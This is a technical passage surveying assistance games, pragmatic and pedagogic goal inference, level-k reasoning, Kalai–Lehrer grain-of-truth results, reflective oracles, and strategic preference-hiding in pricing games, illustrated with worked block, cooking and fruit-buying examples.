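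$$\frac{b}{b + \frac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$, this is 0.33. This assumes that she never makes mistakes, and allowing for mistakes would only lower the value. At 0.33, the assistant expects to earn 0.67 from a second side block and 1.33 from a top block, so it adds a top block and completes the tall shape. If she starts with a top block instead, the assistant is sure that she wants the tall shape and adds a side block. They end up with the tall shape whatever she does, and the same happens for any prior below 1/3.

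Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this a failure of corrigibility, the degree to which people can correct a system that is going wrong. The person can see that the assistant is about to build the wrong thing, but neither of her moves will stop it.

More generally, suppose $k$ actions are equally good for her actual goal, and all of them are among the $m$ actions that are equally good for a rival goal. A single action can then multiply the odds in favour of her goal by at most $m/k$. In the block game that factor is 2, which takes the odds from 1:4 to 1:2.

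The ceiling applies to each action separately. In a longer task with more such choices, the odds would double with each choice, and the assistant would favour the wide shape after the third. The problem is therefore most serious when an assistant has to commit early or cannot undo its actions.

Assuming people are more rational doesn't remove the ceiling, and in some tasks it makes teaching harder. In the navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it modeled the driver as fairly good but imperfect. When it modeled the driver as perfect, many reward functions predicted the same route, so a teacher could not show the robot which one was hers.

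### One more round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past the ceiling by adding a human who anticipates the literal assistant, and then a pragmatic assistant that anticipates her. This amounts to two more steps of level-k reasoning. The human in this model thinks that the literal assistant sometimes picks the worse option by accident. Let $x$ be the probability that it adds a side block after she does, and $y$ the probability that it adds a top block after she does. Her expected rewards are:

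| Her goal | She adds a side block | She adds a top block |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | $2x$ | $-2y$ |
| Tall shape | $2(1-x)$ | $2(1-y)$ |

If she wants the wide shape, a side block is better as long as the assistant makes any mistakes. If she wants the tall shape, either block will probably work, but a top block is safer because it makes the assistant's next step unambiguous. With $b = 0.2$ and moderate noise, $x$ is 0.34 and $y$ is 0.12, so for the tall shape a top block is worth 1.76 to her and a side block is worth 1.32.

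A teacher who always picks the better option therefore adds a side block for the wide shape and a top block for the tall one. An assistant that expects this assigns probability 1 to the wide shape after seeing a side block, whatever its prior was. It then adds the second side block, and they earn the full 2.

The method works only if the person can teach without slowing progress toward the goal. That holds here because a top block is just as good a start to the tall shape as a side block. Each goal also needs at least one action that is best for that goal alone, so there can't be more goals than actions. When a game meets these conditions, finding the solution takes about as much computation as planning for a known goal. But the Minecraft game has $10^{400}$ possible goals, so an assistant could not identify the right one from a single action.

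The person must also choose almost perfectly. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational, so that her odds of choosing one option over another worth $d$ less are $e^{\beta d}$ to 1. With $b = 0.2$ and the same moderate noise in the assistant she imagines, a side block takes the pragmatic assistant's probability for the wide shape to 0.95 if $\beta$ is 10, but only to 0.31 if $\beta$ is 1, which is below the literal assistant's ceiling.

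Finally, she has to imagine a literal assistant that makes enough mistakes. If she thinks it never errs, $x$ and $y$ are both 0 at this prior, and her two options are worth the same for each goal. If she thinks it is only five times more precise than before, a $\beta$ of 10 still gets the pragmatic assistant no further than 0.33. For priors below 1/3, the precision she needs grows exponentially as the imagined assistant becomes more reliable.

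People may not think about assistants this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computed their results for simulated players and tested no human subjects.

### The exact solution

Adding one round of reasoning is a shortcut. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, instead look for a way of teaching and a way of interpreting it that fit each other. In their model, the human sees the assistant's move before making her own. If $Q$ is the value of a pair of moves given her goal and the assistant's belief, then

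$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^A; \theta) \propto \exp\{\beta Q(s, b, a^H, a^A; \theta)\},$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^A; \theta)\, b(\theta),$$

$$Q(s, b, a^H, a^A; \theta) = R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s', b', a'^H, a'^A; \theta)\right].$$

The first line describes a person who usually makes the more valuable move, and the second is the assistant's belief update. The third is a Bellman equation, where $a'^A$ is the assistant's best next move given its new belief.

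The equations are circular because what the person does depends on what her action is worth, which depends on what the assistant will believe, which depends on how it expects her to act. A solver can start from the last step, where there is no future to plan for, and work backwards, looking at each step for choices and interpretations that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. There may be several, so the players have to settle on the same one. The faster planning method of Malik and colleagues, described in the first section, solves this kind of recursion exactly and allows for other patterns of human error.

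Doing nothing can be informative here too, as in the kitchen example from the first section. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, a pragmatic assistant infers from a person's idle turn that she wants soup, not salad, while a literal assistant that sees the same moves does not.

With four recipes and a simulated person who chose well but imperfectly, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair made the right dish 97% of the time. The rate was 46% when the person ignored the assistant's uncertainty and the assistant interpreted her literally. When the person was very erratic, the rates were 29% and 24%, so teaching barely helped. The assistant had a correct model of the person in all of these tests, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when its model is wrong.

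### Which mistake ends worse

Milli and Dragan compare the two ways of misjudging a person. Let $H_0$ be the literal human and $A_0$ the literal assistant, which is the best response to her. Let $H_1$ be a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with $A_0$ as $H_0$ does, and $A_1$ the pragmatic assistant, which is the best response to $H_1$. If $U$ is the payoff they share, then

$$U(H_1, A_1) \ge U(H_1, A_0) \ge U(H_0, A_0) \ge U(H_0, A_1).$$

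The proof takes three lines:

1. $U(H_1, A_1) \ge U(H_1, A_0)$, because $A_1$ is the best response to $H_1$.
2. $U(H_1, A_0) \ge U(H_0, A_0)$, because $H_1$ does at least as well with $A_0$ as $H_0$ does.
3. $U(H_0, A_0) \ge U(H_0, A_1)$, because $A_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

The ranking holds in every game with a shared payoff, even if the person isn't fully rational. It implies that interpreting a literal person as a teacher never gives a better result than interpreting a teacher literally. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assistant is more robust.

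That conclusion needs some care, because a designer chooses the assistant and not the person. The useful comparison is between two assistants for the same person, and the ranking says only that each does best with the kind of person it expects. The block game shows how much the size of the gaps can vary. These are average rewards when the prior is correct, people follow their model exactly and the assistant makes no mistakes:

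| Prior for the wide shape | Literal assistant, either person | Pragmatic assistant, teacher | Pragmatic assistant, literal human | Share of teachers needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 14% |

The pragmatic assistant does badly with literal people because half of those who want the tall shape start with a side block, which leads the assistant to build the wide one. With a prior of 0.1, this error is much worse than the literal assistant's failure to build wide shapes. With a prior of 0.3, it is only slightly worse. All three rows satisfy Milli and Dragan's ranking, but if 30% of people teach, the literal assistant does better in the first two rows and the pragmatic assistant in the third.

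### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan had both kinds of assistant use the recorded routes of the 60 people in the tile experiment to guess which of three colours were safe, which allowed eight possible answers. When simulated teachers produced the routes, the pragmatic assistant was more accurate, as it was built to be. With the real routes, the literal assistant did at least as well, even for people who were trying to teach, though its lead in that group was not statistically significant.

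This is partly because some of the people told to teach didn't teach the way the model assumes. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But at 90%, the pragmatic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that lowered the pragmatic assistant's accuracy more.

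A more accurate model of the teachers did not help. A half-and-half mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted their moves far better than either model alone, but a pragmatic assistant that used the mixture was no better at guessing the safe colours. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how prediction and inference can come apart. Suppose there are two goals and three actions, and nine observations:

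| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model M, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model M, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model N, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model N, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model M matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine actions four times as likely as Model N does. But the assistant must infer the goal from the action. Actions 1 and 3 identify the goal under both models, so the models' inferences differ only in the three cases of action 2. If the two goals start out equally likely, Model M gives each goal probability 1/2 after action 2, so it assigns the three correct answers a joint probability of $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Model N assigns them $\frac13 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac23 = 0.148$, so it is better at inferring the goals even though it is worse at predicting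 the actions.

This result depends on the even prior. Goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1 in the data, and Model N's error happens to offset the mismatch. With a prior of 1/3 on goal 1 and 2/3 on goal 2, Model M would score 0.148 and Model N 0.128. The example is still a fair warning, since designers rarely know how common each goal is, but it doesn't show that accurate human models are generally bad for inference.

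The recordings are also limited because the people who made them were teaching another person and never saw an assistant respond. They had no chance to notice that it had misunderstood a route and try a different one.

### Being able to steer the assistant

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant is more responsive to the person, even if its model of her is inaccurate. In the block game, she can always get the wide shape from it by adding a side block and the tall shape by adding a top block. If she gets the wrong shape because she didn't consider what her move would convey, she can do better next time. With a literal assistant and a prior of 0.2, someone who wants the wide shape has no better move to try.

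This is a good argument for assistants that people use repeatedly and whose mistakes do little harm. It is weaker when the first mistake is serious, or when people can't easily tell which of their actions the assistant misread. The block game has two actions, so a person would soon discover what each one does. In a task with hundreds of actions, a very responsive assistant might react strongly to things the person did for no particular reason.

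Some evidence comes from people who could see the assistant respond. In a small pilot study, Malik and colleagues had 12 people cook with two virtual assistants, one trained on the assumption that the person would teach it and the other on the assumption that the person would ignore it. The first did significantly better with five possible recipes but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. They knew which assistant was trained to be taught, so they had some guidance on how to get the best out of it. Even so, many reported behaving much the same way with both.

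In simulations of the same task with four recipes, whether the person taught mattered more than which assistant she had. Perfectly rational teachers always got the right dish, both from the pragmatic assistant and from a literal one that expected a perfectly rational person. People who were just as rational but did not teach got it about 70% of the time with either assistant. This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers might do better to build assistants that are easy to teach than ones that make clever inferences.

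A designer can also let the assistant work out whether it is being taught. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) studied a program that tries to find a target word by asking whether other words are relevant to it. A person may answer yes to a word that isn't very relevant because she expects this to steer the next question in the right direction. In simulations, a program that assumed such steering did markedly worse when the answers were honest. A program that allowed for both possibilities and learned how much weight to give each did about as well in each case as one that started with the right assumption.

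Peltola and colleagues then had ten students and researchers play 20 rounds each. The program that allowed for both did better than a literal one, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. By contrast, a mixture of the two models did not help in Milli and Dragan's study. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the people in Peltola's study could see what the program asked next and adjust.

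The same idea works in the block game. If a share $q$ of people teach and the rest are literal, the probability of the wide shape after a side block is

$$\frac{2b}{2b + (1-b)(1-q)}.$$

With no teachers, this is the literal assistant's ceiling, and with only teachers it is 1. With 70% teachers and a prior of 0.2, it is 0.63, so the assistant should add a second side block. With the same share of teachers and a prior of 0.1, it is 0.43, so the assistant should add a top block. The two papers therefore disagree partly about $q$, the share of teachers, which neither theory can determine.

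Measuring $q$ from usage logs could be misleading. A literal assistant with a prior of 0.2 builds the tall shape whatever its users do, so they have no reason to place their blocks informatively. A designer reading the logs may then conclude that hardly anyone teaches. The same users might start teaching if the assistant responded to it, but a designer who treats $q$ as a fixed fact about them would keep the literal assistant and never learn whether they would.

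## Self-reference: why two agents cannot always model each other

If a designer adds a level of reasoning to help an assistant keep up with its users, the users can adapt to the changed assistant. Its model of them can then become outdated again, however many levels the designer adds.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes what goes wrong when two players each try to work out exactly what the other will do. If each runs a copy of the other's program to predict its next move, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes. Stopping at a finite level, as I-POMDPs usually do, lets the programs finish but excludes any player who reasons at a higher level.

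### Losing to a player one level up

In some games, leaving out those players leads to very poor results. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher is a level-1 agent in the I-POMDP sense. It considers two possible level-0 opponents, one that shows heads 90% of the time and one that shows tails 90% of the time, and it starts with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the first. After each round it updates these odds by Bayes' rule, and it always shows the side it expects to see.

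A level-2 opponent that knows all this can compute the matcher's next move and show the other side:

| Round | Odds, mostly heads to mostly tails | Matcher shows | Opponent shows | Matcher's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:2 | heads | tails | 58% |
| 2 | 1:6 | tails | heads | 79% |
| 3 | 3:2 | heads | tails | 58% |

The odds return to their starting point every two rounds, so the pattern repeats forever. The matcher expects to win about 68% of the time but never wins. If the designer adds the level-2 opponent to its hypotheses, the matcher becomes a level-3 agent, and a level-4 opponent can beat it in the same way. In general, a level-$l$ agent can learn to predict players below its own level, but a level-$(l+1)$ player with an accurate model of it can win every round.

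A matcher that tossed a fair coin would win half the time against any opponent, and the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to do this. But a Bayesian player is willing to toss a coin only if it thinks its opponent is exactly as likely to play heads as tails.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer found a condition under which Bayesian players do learn to predict each other. Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, gives a formal statement of their theorem. It concerns players who repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player has beliefs about the others' policies and plays a best response to them. The players' beliefs must also contain a grain of truth. If $P$ is the true probability distribution over the course of play, the distribution $Q$ that a player expects must have the form

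$$Q = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)P', \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $P'$ can be any distribution. A somewhat weaker condition is also enough.

Under these assumptions, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the players eventually behave almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing her policy.

The grain of truth, meaning the prior probability that a Bayesian predictor gives to the truth, can be tiny. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard bound on the predictor's total error over the interaction. The bound is proportional to the logarithm of 1 over that prior, so a prior of one in a million allows only twice as much error as a prior of one in a thousand, but there is no bound if the prior is zero.

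The players may move among several equilibria forever instead of settling on one. Levy also constructed a six-player game in which play never comes to resemble any exact equilibrium, even though every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. An error of size $\delta^3$ in the beliefs about one player leads four others to deviate by $\delta$. The errors shrink fast enough to preserve the grain of truth, but the deviations shrink too slowly for play to approach an equilibrium.

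### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a small example in which both players can have a grain of truth. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is another policy of the same kind, so each player's policy is among those the other considers.

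Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response to the larger set of policies is no longer in the set.

Adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Once player 2 includes player 1's best response among her hypotheses, her own best response may change to a policy that player 1 has not considered. If player 1 then adds that policy to his hypotheses, his best response may change too, and so on. The players need a set of policies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

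In 1997, Nachbar proved that in a class of repeated games that includes matching pennies, no set of policies can meet four conditions at once. In Wyeth and colleagues' account, these are:

1. Each player learns to predict the other.
2. Simple changes to a policy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another policy in the set.
3. For every random policy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the random policy gives more than some minimum probability.
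4. Each player has a nearly best response in the set.

By condition 3, the set contains a deterministic version of the matcher's nearly best response, and by condition 2, it also contains that version with heads and tails swapped. If the opponent plays the swapped version, a matcher that has learned to predict the opponent should match it almost every time. But in every round the matcher gives more than the minimum probability to the side the opponent is not showing, so its response cannot be nearly best.

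In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young reach a more pessimistic conclusion about players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. They prove that in some games, no learning rule lets perfectly rational players learn to predict each other, even approximately.

The argument uses matching pennies with a small random amount added to each payoff. A player is then almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so she almost never chooses at random. If her opponent learns to predict her moves, he will exploit them. She will notice and change what she does, and his predictions will fail. As a result, the predicted probability of a move differs substantially from the true one a positive fraction of the time.

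The same difficulty arises in I-POMDPs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open which equilibria, if any, their agents would reach. *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) gives a partial answer for agents whose observations may be incomplete and noisy. If the agents' initial beliefs are compatible with the truth in a sense similar to Kalai and Lehrer's, they reach an approximate subjective equilibrium in finite time. Each agent then best-responds to beliefs that fit what it observes, but they may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

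Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found this hard to demonstrate on a computer because they had trouble finding initial beliefs that were both natural and compatible with the truth. Finite nesting makes such beliefs harder to find because two level-2 agents each consider only level-1 models of the other. Neither's hypotheses include the other unless the other happens to act like a level-1 agent.

### Reflective oracles

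Large sets of policies that contain their own best responses do exist. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built such a set in 2016 using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. A query consists of a program, an input and a probability $p$. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is less than $p$.

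A simple program seems to make such a device impossible. The program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the threshold $p$, here 1/2. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. Players of matching pennies avoid the same problem by tossing a coin.

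With a reflective oracle, a player can look up another player's probabilities without simulating that player. Leike and colleagues consider the set of policies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. This set includes all computable policies, and they prove that it also includes the best responses to a very wide range of priors over the set. Bayesian players with such priors therefore have a grain of truth about each other, meaning that each gives the other's actual policy a nonzero probability.

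No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the right answers, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Their program fills in a table of answers, adding queries and precision at each stage, and backtracks when it finds an inconsistency. For the first ten queries alone, there are about $10^{30}$ possible tables. The construction shows that two agents can in principle predict each other consistently, but an assistant couldn't use it.

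Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian players may do badly if they don't know what game they are playing. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, two players play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the time, while the opponent always shows heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But each player's prior gives high probability to earning nothing ever again if it departs from its routine, so it never departs and never learns that this is false.

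Players who use Thompson sampling avoid this trap and do approach equilibrium. Such a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The random draws make the player explore, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that random exploration is often unsafe because an agent may be unable to recover from some mistakes.

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, found that it had not quite correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide a correct solution and extend limit-computable oracles to players with more than two actions. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players who use the researchers' prior eventually play almost as they would in an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care mostly about the current round, each ends up showing heads about half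 the time.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. The set of policies violates Nachbar's third condition because it contains random policies with no deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the players consider only countably many possibilities, which rules out perturbing payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also shift the players' beliefs so that heads and tails have exactly equal value.

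A more doubtful assumption is that all players use the same reflective oracle. There are many such oracles, and they can give different answers to self-referential questions. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for those who share a culture.

Meulemans and colleagues treat the agent as part of the world it predicts. Their agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can use its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. Two copies of such an agent can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that takes the other's move as given would defect.

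Agents of this kind can provably have a grain of truth about each other, using either reflective oracles or a new alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Reflective oracles assign arbitrary outputs to programs that run forever, which the inductor avoids. But the inductor requires all agents to share one prior, and it limits how many queries they can make per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

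Meulemans and colleagues see a trained neural network as a practical counterpart to the ideal predictor, because it can predict other agents without simulating them. On this view, a model that reasons explicitly through a few levels of "she thinks that I think" uses extra computation to improve an imperfect prediction, without gaining new information. Training networks to approximate the ideal predictor reliably is an open problem.

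### What a shared reward changes

In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to upset the other's predictions. In an assistance game, both players earn the same $J(\pi^H, \pi^A)$. Suppose that the assistant switches to an exact best response to the person, then she switches to an exact best response to the assistant, and so on. Then

$$J(\pi^H_0, \pi^A_0) \le J(\pi^H_0, \pi^A_1) \le J(\pi^H_1, \pi^A_1) \le \dots$$

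because each switch maximises the same number. Milli and Dragan's payoff ranking relies on the same fact. If there are finitely many deterministic policies and the players switch only when they gain, the process must stop at a pair of policies that neither can improve alone. The matching-pennies cycle cannot occur.

The players may still stop at a poor pair. Suppose that a cook is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich, and the assistant does all the cooking. She can't speak to it, but she can ring a bell once or twice at no cost. The right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. There are two perfect codes, and the players succeed only if they use the same one:

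| | Assistant makes soup after one ring | Assistant makes soup after two rings |
|---|---|---|
| Cook rings once for soup | 1 | 0 |
| Cook rings twice for soup | 0 | 1 |

If the players pick codes independently and at random, they succeed half the time, which is no better than if the assistant ignored the bell. With $m$ dishes and $m$ signals there are $m!$ codes, and players who choose this way get the right dish one time in $m$ on average, which is still no better than guessing.

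Ignoring the bell can also be an equilibrium. If the assistant doesn't listen, the cook gains nothing by ringing informatively, and if she rings at random, the assistant gains nothing by listening. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that play will come close to some equilibrium. Players who share a reward also need to find a good one.

The guarantee that payoffs never fall also requires the players to take turns adapting. Suppose the cook and the assistant start with different codes, and both learn after each meal whether it was the right meal. If each assumes the other will keep its code, both switch, and their codes still differ. They could go on like this forever, even though they want the same thing. Each player models the other as fixed when the other is adapting, so neither model has a grain of truth.

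If only one player adapts, the two succeed from the next meal on. A fixed policy is therefore useful here, as long as only one player has it, and an assistant that changes its reading of the bell too readily could be harder to work with than one that changes slowly. Randomness also helps, because if each player switches with probability 1/2 after a failure, exactly one of them switches half the time, and they need two tries on average to agree.

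The coordinator in the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoids the problem by programming both players, so they share a code before the game begins. The players in the block game didn't need an agreement either, because a top block was useless for the wide shape and so already pointed to the tall one. But a ring of the bell has no literal meaning. A cook who ignores the assistant might ring at random, an assistant that expects this ignores the bell, and further levels of reasoning don't give the ring a meaning. Language gives people and assistants many shared conventions, but few of them cover what a pause or a skipped song means.

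Assistance also violates Kalai and Lehrer's assumption that players know their own payoffs. An assistant doesn't know the goal that determines its reward, so it could play a perfect best response to a wrong belief about the goal without seeing anything that corrects the belief. We can rule this out by assuming that whenever the assistant makes a harmful error about the goal, the person can correct it in a way that is worth her effort. That assumption fails in the block game when the assistant is literal and gives the wide shape a low prior.

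### Confidence in the least wrong hypothesis

Since most people seem to think only a few steps ahead, an assistant might not need an infinite hierarchy of models to predict them. But its designer may still leave a particular person's behavior out of the assistant's prior. The forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* argues that this risk is unavoidable, because an agent that is part of its environment cannot ensure that its prior includes the truth about that environment.

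Bayes' rule gives no warning when every hypothesis is false, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another. Suppose that a person's actions are independent draws from a distribution $P$, and the assistant considers two wrong distributions, $P_1$ and $P_2$. By a standard result, its beliefs in them satisfy

$$\frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{b_t(P_1)}{b_t(P_2)} \to D(P \,\|\, P_2) - D(P \,\|\, P_1), \qquad D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

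$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $Q$ predicts data that come from $P$. If one hypothesis has a smaller divergence than the other, the assistant becomes almost certain of that hypothesis, however wrong it is.

Take a cook who wants soup every evening. Her previous assistant used to fetch the tomatoes, so she has got used to starting with something else. A new assistant watches her first move each evening before it begins to help. It considers the two kinds of cook from the first section, with a small allowance for mistakes:

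| First ingredient | Modelled cook who wants soup | Modelled cook who wants a sandwich | The actual cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Meat | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Tomatoes | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Divergence from the actual cook | 0.150 | 0.034 | 0 |

Neither model is right, but the sandwich model predicts her first move better. If the assistant starts at even odds and she takes tomatoes on exactly 10% of evenings, the odds in favour of the sandwich model are about 33 to 1 after 30 evenings and more than 1,000 to 1 after 60. That model is completely wrong about her goal, yet the assistant becomes more confident in it the longer it watches her. An assistant this confident would also see little value in asking her what she wants.

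A designer can guard against this by checking whether the favoured hypothesis fits the data at all. Under the sandwich model, the cook should start with tomatoes on about 2.4 evenings out of 60, but she does so on six. If the model were right, a count that high would occur only about 3% of the time. This test can show that the assistant's hypotheses are missing something, but the designer still has to work out what.

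## Strategic opacity: when either side has reason to hide information

The cook who avoided tomatoes misled her assistant by accident, but other people mislead theirs on purpose because someone could use what the assistant learns against them. Strategic opacity means acting so that others cannot infer one's goal, or infer the wrong one, because knowing it would let them do harm.

There is little to gain from hiding information when a person and her assistant truly share a reward. If she reveals more about her goal and the assistant has a correct model of her, it can still ignore the new information. It therefore changes its behaviour only if it expects to earn a higher reward, which she also receives. This argument fails when the assistant also serves someone else, such as a shop that sets prices, an employer who sets targets, or a partner who shares the account. They may use what they learn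 for their own benefit and leave her worse off.

### A buyer who turns down a good price

Suppose a seller's shopping assistant offers a buyer the same good twice. She values each unit at either 10 or 6, with equal probability, and the seller doesn't know which. The first price is 8. The seller sets the second price after seeing whether she bought, and she accepts any second price up to her value.

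If this were a one-off purchase, a high type (a buyer who values the good at 10) would buy at 8 and a low type would not. A seller who expects this will charge 10 after a purchase and 6 after a refusal. A high type who knows it compares two totals:

| First choice | Gain now | Second price | Gain later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The high-type buyer refuses the price of 8. The low type also refuses, because 8 is too much for her, so a refusal doesn't help tell them apart. The chance that the buyer is a low type is still one half, but a model fitted to one-off purchases puts it at 1, because high types never refused in that data.

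Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because different types act alike, so the seller can't tell them apart by their actions. It holds even if the seller understands what is going on. If the two types are equally likely, the seller earns 6 for certain by setting a second price of 6, but only 5 on average by setting it at 10, because the item then sells only half the time.

Checking the model's fit would have helped with the cook, but it does not help here, because a high type who refuses 8 and accepts 6 does exactly what the model predicts of a low type. Across many buyers, the seller would see the share who accept 8 fall from half to none, but the model can fit that too, on the assumption that all the high types have gone elsewhere.

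The false certainty costs this seller nothing, since 6 is the best second price anyway, but it becomes expensive if 70% of buyers are high types. A seller who trusts the one-off model then sells nothing in the first period and earns 6 in the second. A seller who knows that high types are hiding will, in equilibrium, respond to a refusal by charging 10 half the time. This makes high types indifferent between buying and refusing, and about 36% of them buy at 8. This seller earns 9 on average over the two periods.

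Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. The standard example is the Soviet factory manager who held back output because a good year would lead the planners to raise the target. An office worker has the same reason to work slowly if her assistant tells her employer how long each task took. In the pricing example with even odds, the effect is so strong that no first price would separate the types. A high type would reveal her type only for an immediate gain of at least 4, so the price would have to be 6 or less, and low types would buy at that price too.

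Expanding the assistant's prior to include a buyer who always refuses to pay 8 would not solve this in general, because the same buyer would happily pay 8 in a shop with fixed prices.

### Bluffing buyers and sceptical sellers

Interactive POMDPs can show what happens when both sides keep reasoning about each other. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer who first walks to one of two stalls to fetch an apple or an orange while a seller watches. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and she buys one. The values she places on the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two prices and the distances to the two stalls. The distance she walks is subtracted from her payoff.

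A naive buyer treats the two choices separately, and a trusting seller infers her tastes by assuming that she does. A strategic buyer plans for how the trusting seller will interpret her choices, and a sceptical seller knows that she plans this way. The highest-level buyer anticipates the sceptical seller.

The simulated buyers sometimes make mistakes, which this example leaves out to keep the logic simple. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. The seller initially treats all tastes as equally likely. If the buyer fetches the orange, a trusting seller infers that it is worth at least 9 to her and charges 9 for the next one. If she takes the apple, the seller learns only that she values apples at 1 or more, which is true of most buyers, so the best price for an orange is then 4.75.

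| What she fetches | Gain from fetching | Price of an orange | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, trusting seller | 0.5 | 9 | 1 |
| Apple, trusting seller | −0.5 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Apple, sceptical seller | −0.5 | 5 | 4 |

With these distances, a buyer does better by taking the apple whatever her tastes, so the sceptical seller learns nothing from the choice and charges 5 for each fruit. Alon and colleagues found the same kind of pooling in their simulations when one fruit was very close. When the distances are less lopsided, buyers give up more by bluffing, so they distort their choices less. With the apple 7 steps away, a strategic buyer leans towards it only if it is worth about 7.5 to her, whereas a naive buyer would do so at 7. The buyer at the top of the hierarchy can do little to mislead the sceptical seller, because he already discounts most of the tricks she could try.

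Scepticism has its own drawback, since it discards honest signals along with bluffs. Simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* show overly cautious agents mistaking an honest partner for a trickster and losing out as a result. An assistant that had learned from bluffing buyers could make this mistake with a person who was trying to teach it. Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to the capacity for nested reasoning combined with conflicting rewards, rather than to that capacity alone. In the block game, where the players' rewards coincide, the same kind of reasoning produced teaching.

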